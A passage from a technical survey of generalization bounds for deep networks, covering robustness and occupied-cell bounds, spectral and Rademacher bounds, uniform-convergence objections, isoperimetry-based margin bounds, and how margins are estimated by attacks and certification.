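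A classifier without training errors needs far fewer than 300 samples per cell, though. If ε = 0, it makes no errors in occupied cells, so its expected error is at most the total probability of the empty cells. By the argument used to repair the proof, this is at most (ln(K choose T) + ln(K/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For the data on a line in ten dimensions, this bound is 3.0 percentage points instead of 50. The bound stays below 1 as long as occupied cells hold about 23 samples each on average.

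### What the experiments on K and T measure

Kawaguchi and colleagues compared the cell counts K and T on synthetic data and on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They did not measure ε or evaluate the whole bound.

For their main comparison, they scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and divided its range into ten intervals, which gives K = 10ᵈ. On the synthetic data, with 1,000 samples per trial, K grew exponentially with d, but T did not. On the image collections, T was tiny compared with K, but this would be true even if every image had its own cell, because T cannot exceed n, and K is 10⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST and 10³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10.

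With so many cells, even the logarithm of K is large. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, L is about 7,077. With 50,000 images, the bound would be 1.19 even if every image fell into a single cell. For MNIST, with 60,000 images, the bound falls below 1 only if the images occupy at most three cells, but they occupy at least ten because cells are split by label. The improvement from K to T does not make the bound informative for either dataset.

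Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser partitions. In one experiment, they reduced each image to three numbers and divided the resulting cube into a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. With datasets of about 60,000 images, fewer than 30 of the 1,000 cells contained any. They conclude that their bound is much tighter here too, but the counts alone do not establish this. At T = 30 and δ = 0.05, their term is 0.186, which is larger than the old term, 0.152. Theirs is smaller only if T is at most 20 or if one uses the improved constant, which gives 0.114.

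These cells are also of little use for a margin argument. Each of the three numbers is a randomly weighted average of all the pixels, with positive weights, so the cells mainly group images by overall brightness. Two very different images can share a cell, and we can't infer the prediction at one from a large distance between the other and the decision boundary. ε is 1 unless, within each occupied cell, the classifier is always right or always wrong on images with the same label.

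Their third kind of partition uses unlabelled images. They kept 5,000 labelled images from most collections and assigned every input to its nearest unlabelled image, so each unlabelled image defines a cell. This partition follows the structure of the data more closely and, as required, does not depend on the labelled training set. For CIFAR-10 it gives K = 45,000. They again found T to be well below K, but it had to be, because 5,000 labelled images can occupy at most 5,000 cells. The bound would fall below 1 at δ = 0.05 only if those images occupied 36 cells or fewer.

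### Replacing the worst cell by an average

The occupied-cell bound still contains the original ε, so one occupied cell with both right and wrong predictions can make it vacuous. Than and colleagues combine the occupied-cell term with their local version of ε, which averages a separate εᵢ for each cell. Each εᵢ is the largest difference in loss between a training sample and any possible sample in that cell.

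They also prove two smaller bounds. Let ε̄ᵢ be the average difference in loss between the training samples in cell i and new samples there, and let aᵢ again be the average loss on those new samples. Write U for the occupied-cell term. With high probability, the expected error is at most Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ + U, and

Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ ≤ training error + Σ (nᵢ/n)ε̄ᵢ ≤ training error + Σ (nᵢ/n)εᵢ.

These local terms can still be derived from a margin. If the cells are split by label and every training sample has an input margin larger than the diameter of its cell, then every εᵢ and ε̄ᵢ is zero under the 0-1 loss. For a loss that changes gradually, εᵢ is at most the cell's diameter times the loss's Lipschitz constant within that cell. A region where the loss is steep then affects the bound only in proportion to the number of training samples in it, whereas the original ε depends on the steepest cell that contains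 training data.

Without a margin or a similar guarantee, the local terms depend on how the classifier behaves on samples outside the training set. Than and colleagues used the 50,000 labelled validation images to estimate these terms for the 20 ImageNet networks mentioned earlier. Each of their 10,000 cells held, on average, about 128 training images and five validation images.

They used a refined form of U, also from Kawaguchi and colleagues, that weights each occupied cell by the classifier's average loss there and adds a term for the worst empty cell. If all 10,000 cells are occupied, the simple form is about 1.04 at δ = 0.01, while their estimates of the refined form were between 0.28 and 0.32. The table gives the complete bounds for five of the networks. For comparison, the last column shows the test error plus Hoeffding's term for 50,000 images.

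| Network | Test error | Worst cell, ε | Local worst case, εᵢ | Local average, ε̄ᵢ | Cell losses, aᵢ | Test error plus Hoeffding's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 | 0.309 |
| VGG-19 | 0.276 | 1.470 | 1.469 | 0.821 | 0.591 | 0.283 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.231 | 1.393 | 1.392 | 0.673 | 0.522 | 0.238 |
| ResNet-152, newer weights | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.184 |
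| Swin Transformer V2, base size | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 | 0.166 |

Averaging the worst cases barely helps, because nearly every cell contains some mistake. The estimates of ε and εᵢ can also be too small, but not too large, because a finite set of images may miss the worst possible one. Both bounds that use averages are below 1 for all 20 networks.

However, the bound with cell losses is hardly a prediction from the training set. Its main term, Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ, is the expected error, Σ pᵢaᵢ, with slightly different weights. For ResNet-18, this term is estimated at 0.310, close to the test error of 0.302. Anyone who has the labelled images needed to estimate aᵢ can measure the error on them directly. If the network was chosen without those images, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a far better guarantee, as the last column shows.

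The version with ε̄ᵢ is larger because it counts many mistakes twice. ResNet-18 has a training error of 0.212. If its error rates on training and new samples were 0.212 and 0.310 in every cell, the losses on a training sample and a new sample would differ with probability 0.212 · 0.690 + 0.310 · 0.788 ≈ 0.391. Adding the training error gives 0.603, close to the reported estimate of 0.602.

### Smaller cells and unreliable estimates

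Smaller cells reduce the local worst-case term but increase U. Than and colleagues measured both for a ResNet-18 that was trained on CIFAR-10 and misclassified 5.8 percent of the validation images. The values of U are for δ = 0.01.

| Cells, K | Training error plus local worst case | Training error plus local average | U | Complete worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 1.02 |
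| 500 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.158 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.353 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 2.299 | 2.58 |

The worst-case bound is vacuous at every size. The average version works best with the fewest cells, giving about 0.08. Cells that large have no connection to a margin, and the result comes from estimating average losses rather than showing that predictions are constant.

The estimates can be unreliable. For the same network and K = 100, Than and colleagues report 0.01 for Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ. Adding U gives a "bound" of about 0.03, half the error rate they measured on the validation set. They acknowledge that this quantity tends to underestimate the true error, and describe the fact that their bounds are below 1 as "only empirical".

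### A bound computed from the training set alone

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to remove the need for such estimates. Many earlier bounds below 1 apply to a compressed or randomized version of a network. Than and Phan's bound is meant to apply to the original network, and computing it requires only the training error and the number of training samples in each cell.

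Let c be a constant slightly above 1. For the 0-1 loss, and within certain limits on c and δ₁, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √(v ln(1/δ₁)) + (1 + √2) √(ln(4K/δ)) · Σ √nᵢ / n + 4T ln(4K/δ)/n,

where v = c/(2n) + (c²/2) Σ (nᵢ/n)² + c² √(2 ln(2K/δ)/n).

The last two terms of the bound are a simplified version of the occupied-cell term. The term with v replaces ε and is smallest when the samples are spread evenly over many cells, but then the other terms grow. With a fixed number of cells K, v does not tend to zero as n grows. Than and Phan therefore let K increase with n, and suggest a choice of K for which the bound approaches the training error at a rate of about n^(−1/4).

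The bound was evaluated on 30 pretrained ImageNet networks, the largest with 645 million parameters, using 200 cells and a stated confidence of 95 percent. One partition used random points in the input space as cell centres, and another used the centres of clusters in the validation images. The figures below are percentages.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound, random centres | Bound, validation clusters |
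|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 13.1 | 23.9 | 49.8 | 39.6 |
| Swin Transformer, base size | 6.5 | 16.4 | 43.1 | 33.0 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 3.8 | 15.6 | 40.5 | 30.3 |
| Vision Transformer L/16 | 3.5 | 20.3 | 40.1 | 30.0 |

The bound is the training error plus an amount that depends only on the partition and the training images. For a given partition, this amount is the same for every network, about 36.7 percentage points with random centres and 26.5 with validation clusters, so the bound ranks networks by training error alone. It puts the Vision Transformer slightly ahead of ConvNeXt, although the Vision Transformer's test error is almost five points higher.

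### Why the bound fails for trained networks

A lookup table like the one in the first section, built from the ImageNet training images, shows that the theorem is false as stated. The table has zero training error, and the cell counts are the same as before, so the bound with validation clusters limits its expected error to 26.5 percent. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the table returns the same class for every new image, so it is wrong on about 99.9 percent of them. Than and Phan explicitly allow the classifier to depend on the training set, so their theorem covers the table.

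The proof goes wrong where it compares a classifier's average loss on the training samples in a cell with its average loss on new samples there. It conditions on the trained classifier and then treats the training samples as fresh, independent draws from their cells, which they are not, because training selected the classifier for doing well on those samples. For the lookup table, the training samples in every cell have loss 0, while almost all new samples have loss 1.

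The argument assumes that the classifier was chosen without looking at the samples, so the ImageNet figures in the table are not guarantees for the trained networks, even though all of them are larger than the test errors. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to a classifier chosen without looking at the samples, and with 1.28 million samples it limits the gap to about 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence.

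Changing the constants cannot fix a bound of this form, because it depends only on training error and cell counts. A useful network and a lookup table can have the same values for these, so the bound must be large enough for both. In Xu and Mannor's theorem, ε distinguishes the two. The lookup table's prediction can change immediately next to a training image, so its margin is practically zero, and ε is 1 for any cells built from small balls. Than and Phan's bound contains neither a margin nor any other term that could distinguish them.

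Than and Phan also propose Σ aᵢ√(nᵢ/n) as a measure of how well a network's local errors match the distribution of the data. Across six networks, its correlation with the test error was 0.986, but they computed aᵢ from the validation images, so the measure is a weighted sum of validation errors. They also compared the test error with the part of their general bound beyond the training error. The correlation was 0.992 when they computed that part from validation images but only 0.793 when they used training images, about the same as the 0.790 for the training error alone.

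## Bounds that measure the set of classifiers instead of the input space

The robustness theorem allows for every pattern of right and wrong cells, so its bound grows with the number of cells. The main alternative limits the size of the set of functions the network could have learned. If that set is small enough, training error is close to expected error for every function in it, including the one the network learns.

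### Rademacher complexity

Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite set, so one cannot simply count them. Rademacher complexity, introduced earlier as the Rademacher average, instead measures how well a set F of functions can fit random labels. Give each training input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Then

R(F) = average over the coin flips of max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ), with the maximum over all f in F.

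For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, the sum divided by n is 1 minus twice the error rate on the random labels. If the best classifier in the set typically gets 10 percent of them wrong, R(F) = 0.8. A single classifier has R(F) = 0, and a set that can fit every labelling has R(F) = 1. By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in F satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + R(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

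where R(F) is now also an average over training sets.

The two approaches give similar bounds for majority voting in the 8 × 8 grid. The rule can produce any classifier that is constant on each of the 64 squares, and for this set R(F) is at most √(64/n). With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound based on R(F) limits the gap to 9.2 percentage points. The robustness theorem gives 13.5 points, or 6.8 with the halved constant. Measuring the set of functions therefore helps only if the network can produce far fewer functions than the cells allow.

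A useful bound has to restrict the set of networks, for example by limiting their weights. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on random labels, and it fitted all of them. A set of two-class networks that can do this has Rademacher complexity R(F) = 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, restrict the set through the norms of the weight matrices. Consider a network with L layers, weight matrices A₁, …, A_L and ReLU activations. Let ‖Aᵢ‖ be the spectral norm of Aᵢ, and let bᵢ be the sum of the lengths of its rows, each of which holds the weights into one unit. The spectral complexity is

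G = (‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖) · (Σ (bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

If every input has length B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all such networks and all τ > 0 simultaneously,

expected error ≤ (share of training samples with output margin at most τ) + Õ(BG/(τ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the largest layer width. One can also measure bᵢ from a reference matrix fixed in advance instead of from zero. The identity is a sensible choice for a residual network.

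The proof covers the set of functions instead of the set of inputs by replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. The error from replacing one layer's matrix grows by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, which is why that product appears in G. The number of combinations of listed matrices is enormous, but only its logarithm enters the bound, while the robustness bound contains the number of cells itself.

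*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without the norms would be invalid, because rescaling the weights changes the output margin. The table compares the spectral bound with the robustness bound for data on a k-dimensional manifold.

| | Robustness bound | Spectral bound |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Input margin γ | Output margin τ |
| Main term proportional to | 1/√(γᵏn) | G/(τ√n) |
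| Samples needed if the margin halves | 2ᵏ times as many | 4 times as many |
| Depth and width | No direct effect | Product of spectral norms, row lengths, logarithm of the width |
| Data, besides independent draws | Few enough balls must cover the possible inputs | Only the lengths of the inputs matter |

The output margin divided by the product of the spectral norms is √2 times the guaranteed input margin from the earlier section on Jacobians. At fixed bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖, the spectral bound is therefore inversely proportional to this guaranteed margin, while the robustness bound is inversely proportional to γ^(k/2). The spectral bound depends on the margin much less strongly than the robustness bound at k = 20, equally strongly at k = 2 and more strongly at k = 1. But the robustness bound can use the true input margin, which can be far larger than the guaranteed one.

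The spectral bound is also far from informative for ordinary networks. In a four-layer MNIST network with 784 units in each hidden layer, orthogonal hidden matrices and ten orthonormal rows in the last layer, the product of the spectral norms is 1, but the row lengths make G about 4,200. For images scaled to length 1, the output margin cannot exceed √2. With 60,000 images, BG/(τ√n) is therefore at least 12 before the hidden constants and logarithms are included.

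It is more useful for comparing networks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The distributions of output margins looked similar for both, but once the margins were divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of the spectral norms kept growing during training even after the generalization gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

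No proof that limits only the product of the spectral norms can avoid depending on it. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of such a set is at least proportional to that product. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the problem by changing the margin. Their all-layer margin is the size of the smallest set of simultaneous perturbations, one at each layer, that makes the network misclassify a sample. Each perturbation counts relative to the size of the layer's input. For a network without training errors, and up to logarithms and smaller terms, the expected error is at most of order

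(C₁ + … + C_L)/√n · √(average of 1/mᵢ²),

where mᵢ is the all-layer margin of training sample i and the C's measure the complexity of the individual layers. The complexities add up instead of multiplying. The margins can still shrink with depth, but Wei and Ma bound them using Jacobians and hidden-layer sizes measured on the training data, which can be much smaller than the worst case.

Averaging also reduces the influence of a single difficult sample. If 99 samples have margin 1 and one has margin 0.1, the square root of the average inverse squared margin is 1.41, whereas a bound based on the smallest margin would use 1/0.1 = 10.

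### The objection to uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the generalization gap for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can fail even when the set contains only classifiers that training produces.

They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST with one sample per step, until 99 percent of the training samples had an output margin of at least 10. As the number of training samples n increased, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the spectral bound and a related one grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as many samples, the error falls by a factor of about 3.3 while the bounds rise by a factor of at least 6.6. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Larger batches gave better results.

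The theoretical example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, with n the number of training samples. Each input also has a noise part with D random coordinates and a squared length of about 32. One training step from zero sets the signal weights to 2nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training samples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

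For a new sample, the signal adds 4 to the score in the direction of the correct label, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, so fewer than one new sample in 20,000 is misclassified. A training sample's own noise adds another 32 in the direction of the correct label, for a total of about 36.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training sample leaves the signal's contribution at 4 but makes the noise contribute −32, so the classifier gets every altered sample wrong. Yet the altered set s′ has the same distribution as the original training set s. A uniform convergence bound may exclude an unlikely collection of training sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. It therefore cannot exclude the altered set for each learned classifier separately, and it has to allow for a gap close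 to 1.

The same thing happened with a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified these moved points, although its error on ordinary test points was low and fell as the training set grew. It still predicted each point's original label after the point had moved 0.1 to the other sphere, where that label was wrong.

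### Whether the robustness bound escapes

This objection also applies to the robustness theorem, even though the theorem concerns only the one classifier that the algorithm learned. The theorem's cells are fixed in advance, and the altered training set leads to the same problem.

Suppose that fixed cells give ε = 0 for nearly all training sets in the linear example. The classifier learned from s is then correct throughout every cell that s occupies. It is wrong on all of s′, so s and s′ share no cells, and their cell frequencies differ by a total of 2. The frequencies of at least one set must therefore differ from the true cell probabilities by a total of 1 or more. But each set is distributed like a random training set, so with probability at least 1 − δ this difference is no larger than the theorem's second term. For small δ, that term must be at least 1, and the bound is vacuous.

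The sharper bound for classifiers without training errors also fails. It limits the total probability of the empty cells, but s and s′ share no occupied cells, so for at least one of them, the empty cells have a total probability of at least 50 percent.

More generally, if fixed cells give ε = 0 for nearly all training sets, the theorem's second term also bounds the difference between each learned classifier's expected error and its error on any other typical training set. The robustness bound is then a form of uniform convergence, so it can be small only where uniform convergence also gives a small bound.

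The input margins in the example are also misleading. The weight vector has length 6√n, so training samples are about 6/√n from the boundary, while new samples are about 0.67/√n from it. With n = 10,000 samples, the training margins are about 0.06, although any two samples are typically 8 apart.

Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay. Their examples also do not show that ordinary image classifiers behave this way. They conjecture that training finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many small fluctuations near the training samples.

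### An average margin instead of the smallest

In March 2026, von Berg and colleagues combined the two approaches by measuring how many classifiers have a large input margin on average. For a two-class classifier, they define S as the expected input margin of a new sample, so a few samples close to the boundary hardly affect S. Pseudo-robustness also tolerates such samples, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension. Von Berg and colleagues avoid this growth by making an assumption about the data.

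The assumption is isoperimetry: any function that changes slowly with the input is nearly constant on most of the data. More precisely, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that describes the data. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, c is about 1. With d = 3,072 and L = 1, the probability that f differs from its average by more than 0.1 is then less than one in two million. Gaussian data also satisfy the condition, as do some curved manifolds, for which the intrinsic dimension takes the place of d.

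Now take a finite set of N classifiers, fixed in advance, whose expected margins are all above S. If ln N ≥ n, the sharper of the two versions of the theorem is

R(F) ≤ A · max{1/√n, (√c/S) · √(ln N/(nd)), 2 exp(−dS²/(8c))},

where A is an unspecified constant. The usual bound for N classifiers is √(2 ln N/n), which is vacuous here because ln N ≥ n. For d = 3,072, c = 1 and ln N = 10n, the usual bound is 4.5, while the middle term of the new one is 0.057/S, or 0.11 for S = 0.5. Apart from constants, the new bound is better whenever S exceeds √(c/d), which is 0.018 in this case.

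The proof replaces each classifier with a function of the signed distance to its decision boundary, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The function rises linearly from −1 to +1 within S/2 of the boundary and is constant elsewhere. It has Lipschitz constant 2/S, so isoperimetry limits how well it can fit random labels, and a union bound over N functions gives the middle term. The function differs from the classifier only within S/2 of the boundary. The margin changes slowly with the input, so by isoperimetry few inputs have less than half the average margin, and the last term bounds their probability.

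### The conditions of the sharper version

The main term in the more general version of the theorem is (√c/S) · ln N/(n√d), which is larger by a factor of √(ln N/n). To remove this factor, von Berg and colleagues add two conditions. One class must include its boundary points, so that the sign of the distance always determines the prediction. The input space must also be path-connected, meaning that a path of possible inputs joins any two inputs. They use this condition to show that the signed distance changes no faster than the input.

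Their proof, however, uses the straight line between two inputs, and path-connectedness does not guarantee that every point on this line is a possible input. In a horseshoe-shaped input space with a different class at each tip, the signed distance can change twice as fast as the input. It cannot change faster than that in any input space, so the theorem holds with larger constants and without assuming path-connectedness.

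### How large the average margin can be

Isoperimetry also limits S itself. Suppose that a classifier assigns each label to half of the inputs. The distance from an input to the region labelled B has Lipschitz constant 1 and is 0 for half of the inputs. By isoperimetry, its average is then at most √((2c/d) ln 4). The same holds for the distance to the region labelled A, and S is the sum of the two averages, so

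S ≤ √((8c/d) ln 4).

For d = 3,072 and c = 1, this is 0.06. Substituting it into the last term of the theorem gives exactly 1/2. The constant A is larger than 1 in the proof, so if the set contains even one such balanced classifier, the bound on the gap stays above 50 percentage points for any number of samples.

Larger margins are possible if the data form separate clusters, for example one per class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. But the extension has to use the average margin within each cluster. If 90 percent of the data lie in a cluster far from the boundary, S is large even if the classifier memorizes random labels in the other cluster, which has the remaining 10 percent.

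A large S is also no evidence of good generalization unless the set of classifiers is limited. For example, a lookup table on the unit sphere with d = 3,072 could predict A at the stored A samples and B everywhere else. Even with 50,000 stored samples, a new input is typically more than 1.3 from all of them, so S is above 1.3. But every stored A sample has margin 0, and the table is wrong on half of all new inputs if the classes are equally common. The theorem accounts for this through N. If a finite set contains such a table for every possible training set, with small balls in place of points, identifying one table requires n locations with d coordinates each, so ln N is at least of order nd and the bound is no longer small.

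Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether their bound avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's objection. The bound does not avoid it in the linear example, because it also covers a fixed set of classifiers. With c = 32 and one parameter per coordinate, the middle term is about 8.5 for every n, before constants and logarithms.

### Infinite sets need a margin in the scores

For networks with real-valued weights, the usual method replaces the weights with the nearest point on a fine grid and applies the finite bound to the grid. This works only if a small change in the weights changes few predictions, and a large input margin does not guarantee that. In an example by von Berg and colleagues, the score is w · tanh(x), and the prediction is its sign. The boundary is at x = 0 for every nonzero w, but changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses almost every prediction.

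They therefore also require the scores to stay away from zero on average. Their normalized co-stability is the average absolute score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. It is never larger than S, for the reason given in the section on Jacobians. Replacing S with this ratio gives a bound for infinite sets of classifiers, with the number of parameters p times a logarithm in place of ln N.

The ratio alone is not enough, however, because in the tanh example it is the same for w = 0.001 and w = 1. The theorem also requires a lower limit on the average score itself and a grid that is fine compared with that limit. The corollary omits this grid requirement and allows any spacing. With a coarse enough grid, the dependence on p would disappear, which cannot be right. A fine grid repairs the result but makes the logarithm larger.

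### Fitting noise with a large margin

These bounds also limit what a small network can do. Suppose that every classifier in the set has an expected error of at least R*, for instance because some labels are random. A classifier whose training error is below R* − η must then have a gap of more than η. If n is large enough, von Berg and colleagues' bound allows such a gap only if

S < max{(3A/η) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) ln(6A/η))}, where p = ln N.

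For large d, a classifier can therefore fit noisy data with a large average margin only if p is of order nd. If p is close to n, its average margin must be of order 1/√d. However, a network with nd parameters can still have a small margin.

For balanced classifiers and a single isoperimetric distribution, the inequality doesn't improve on the limit of √((8c/d) ln 4), which holds whether or not the classifier fits the data. The second expression in the maximum is larger than this limit because A > 1 and η < 1. The result is informative for classifiers, such as the lookup table, that predict one class everywhere except in small regions.

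The result extends a theorem from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) about the Lipschitz constant of real-valued functions. If such a function's mean squared training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithms. The main idea is easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can equal one of the two labels only with probability of about exp(−d/L²), so it fits n samples with probability of about exp(−nd/L²). It is therefore unlikely that any of N such functions fits the samples unless ln N is at least about nd/L².

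Bubeck and Sellke also show that nd parameters are essentially enough to fit the data smoothly. Random samples on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a smooth bump of the right height can be placed at each one. This takes n(d + 1) parameters for the samples' coordinates and labels. They also compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, which they call highly speculative as a comparison. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about one million and ten million. In the experiments, networks became accurate under adversarial perturbations at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million.

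The law describes how quantities scale and gives no useful numbers at realistic sizes. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states a version with explicit constants, in which the Lipschitz constant is at least

(η/512) · √(nd/(cQ)).

Here Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. For η = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 only if nd is more than 26 million times cQ. The theorem also requires about three million samples at δ = 0.01.

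### From the law to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns training error and steepness. They left open how these relate to robust generalization, the difference between expected and training loss when each input is perturbed by up to ρ in the way that most increases the loss. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for the squared error.

If a function has training loss r and Lipschitz constant L, perturbing the training inputs by at most ρ raises the training loss to at most (√r + Lρ)². The expected loss under perturbation is at least the noise level σ², so the robust gap is at least σ² − (√r + Lρ)². With σ² = 0.25, r = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.16. A smooth function that fits noise must therefore have a large robust gap. But with no perturbation the lower bound is 0.21, so the gap comes from fitting the noise, not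 from the perturbations.

More and colleagues combine this limit with the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz functions. They find that L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had found for ordinary fitting without the isoperimetry assumption. The rate arises because n samples in d dimensions can be about n^(−1/d) apart, so fitting different labels at neighbouring samples requires a slope of about n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this factor is only 1.004. When More and colleagues consider only functions with small losses, their lower limit on L also depends on ρ and on how small the losses are.

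### Experiments with wider networks

Von Berg and colleagues tested whether the average margin grows with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared reached at least 99 percent training accuracy. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. To estimate S, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each test image's prediction.

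On CIFAR-10, S, normalized co-stability and test accuracy all rose with width and then levelled off. Weight norms did not follow test accuracy in the same way. On MNIST, S also rose with width in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, which suggests that the Lipschitz condition for infinite sets is a technical requirement of the proof.

The fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50 percent on CIFAR-10, so the gap was still about 50 percentage points when S levelled off. A larger average margin was associated with higher accuracy but did not mean that the networks generalized well. Von Berg and colleagues did not calculate their bound for any of these networks.

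In eight-layer networks on MNIST, S at first fell as width increased, contrary to the pattern. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the widest had needed only two, and longer training tends to increase margins. When every network trained for seven passes, S rose with width. S also rose among the wider networks when the widths were extended to 16,384 units. The amount of training can thus affect S as much as the number of parameters can.

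The experiments do not test the figure of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million if d is the number of features, but the largest fully connected network had only about 36 million parameters, and S had already levelled off by that size. With an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26, nd would be about 0.7 to 1.3 million, and most of the networks had more parameters than that. Successful searches give upper limits on the margin, but failed ones count as 2.0 even if the true margin is larger, so the estimates of S are neither upper nor lower limits.

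In another test with Gaussian data, S rose with width and then levelled off when the variance was small. When the variance was large, which weakens isoperimetry, S rose at first but fell in the widest networks. These results agree with the role of c in the theory, although von Berg and colleagues note that confirming it would require testing more widths and more complex data.

### A separate complexity for each trained network

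Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, published in May, assign a complexity to each trained network instead of one to the whole set. Their measure depends on how many directions the data actually use at each layer. If layer l has dₗ units and its inputs effectively vary in eₗ directions, the gap is, in simplified form, at most of order

√((1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) eₗ).

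A bound based on the number of parameters would replace each term with dₗ · dₗ₋₁. For five layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units each, and n = 50,000, that bound is 10. The new formula gives 1.4 if the data use ten directions at each layer and 0.45 if they use one. The new formula contains no product of norms, input margin or covering number of the input space.

In Li and Xu's experiments, the number of directions fell during training, and larger networks often had lower complexity. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most layers used almost none of the available directions. The bound can therefore decrease as a network grows, even though the parameter count increases.

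Nagarajan and Kolter show that their objection also applies to bounds that assign a separate value to each classifier. It does not directly apply to Li and Xu's bound, which also depends on the training inputs and so could be small for a classifier on its own training set and large for the same classifier on the altered set.

But the version of the bound that holds without further conditions depends partly on the unknown data distribution. Calculating the bound from the training set alone requires assuming that the directions the training data occupy at each layer match those of new data. Li and Xu do not establish when trained networks satisfy this condition.

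## What measurements show about margins and test error

A bound that is too loose to guarantee anything can still identify a quantity that helps predict test error. If large margins help networks generalize, networks with larger margins should make fewer mistakes on new images than others that fit the same training images. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of trained networks, and the results depend on which margin they measure and how they measure it.

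### Estimating a margin from above and from below

An attack searches for a small change to an input that alters the prediction, so the size of the change it finds is only an upper bound on the margin. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether such a change exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm can decide this efficiently in every case. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where they could compute the exact distance to the nearest such change, a pool of seven attacks overestimated it by only 2.04 to 4.65 percent on average.

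Attacks that use less computation can perform much worse. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found this method much less effective in networks trained well past their best test loss. Away from the decision boundary, the gradients of these networks were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

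Certification methods give a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a ball of radius ε around the input, they compute a lower limit on the score of the predicted class and an upper limit on the score of every other class. If the lower limit exceeds all the upper limits, every point in the ball gets the same prediction. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) finds the largest such ε by binary search. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) also uses the largest certified ε as the lower bound.

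Certified and experimental estimates of robustness can be far apart. Randomized smoothing, a leading way to certify robustness, classifies an input by a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports a notable gap between the robustness this method certifies and the robustness measured in experiments. The certificates also apply only to the vote, not to the original network.

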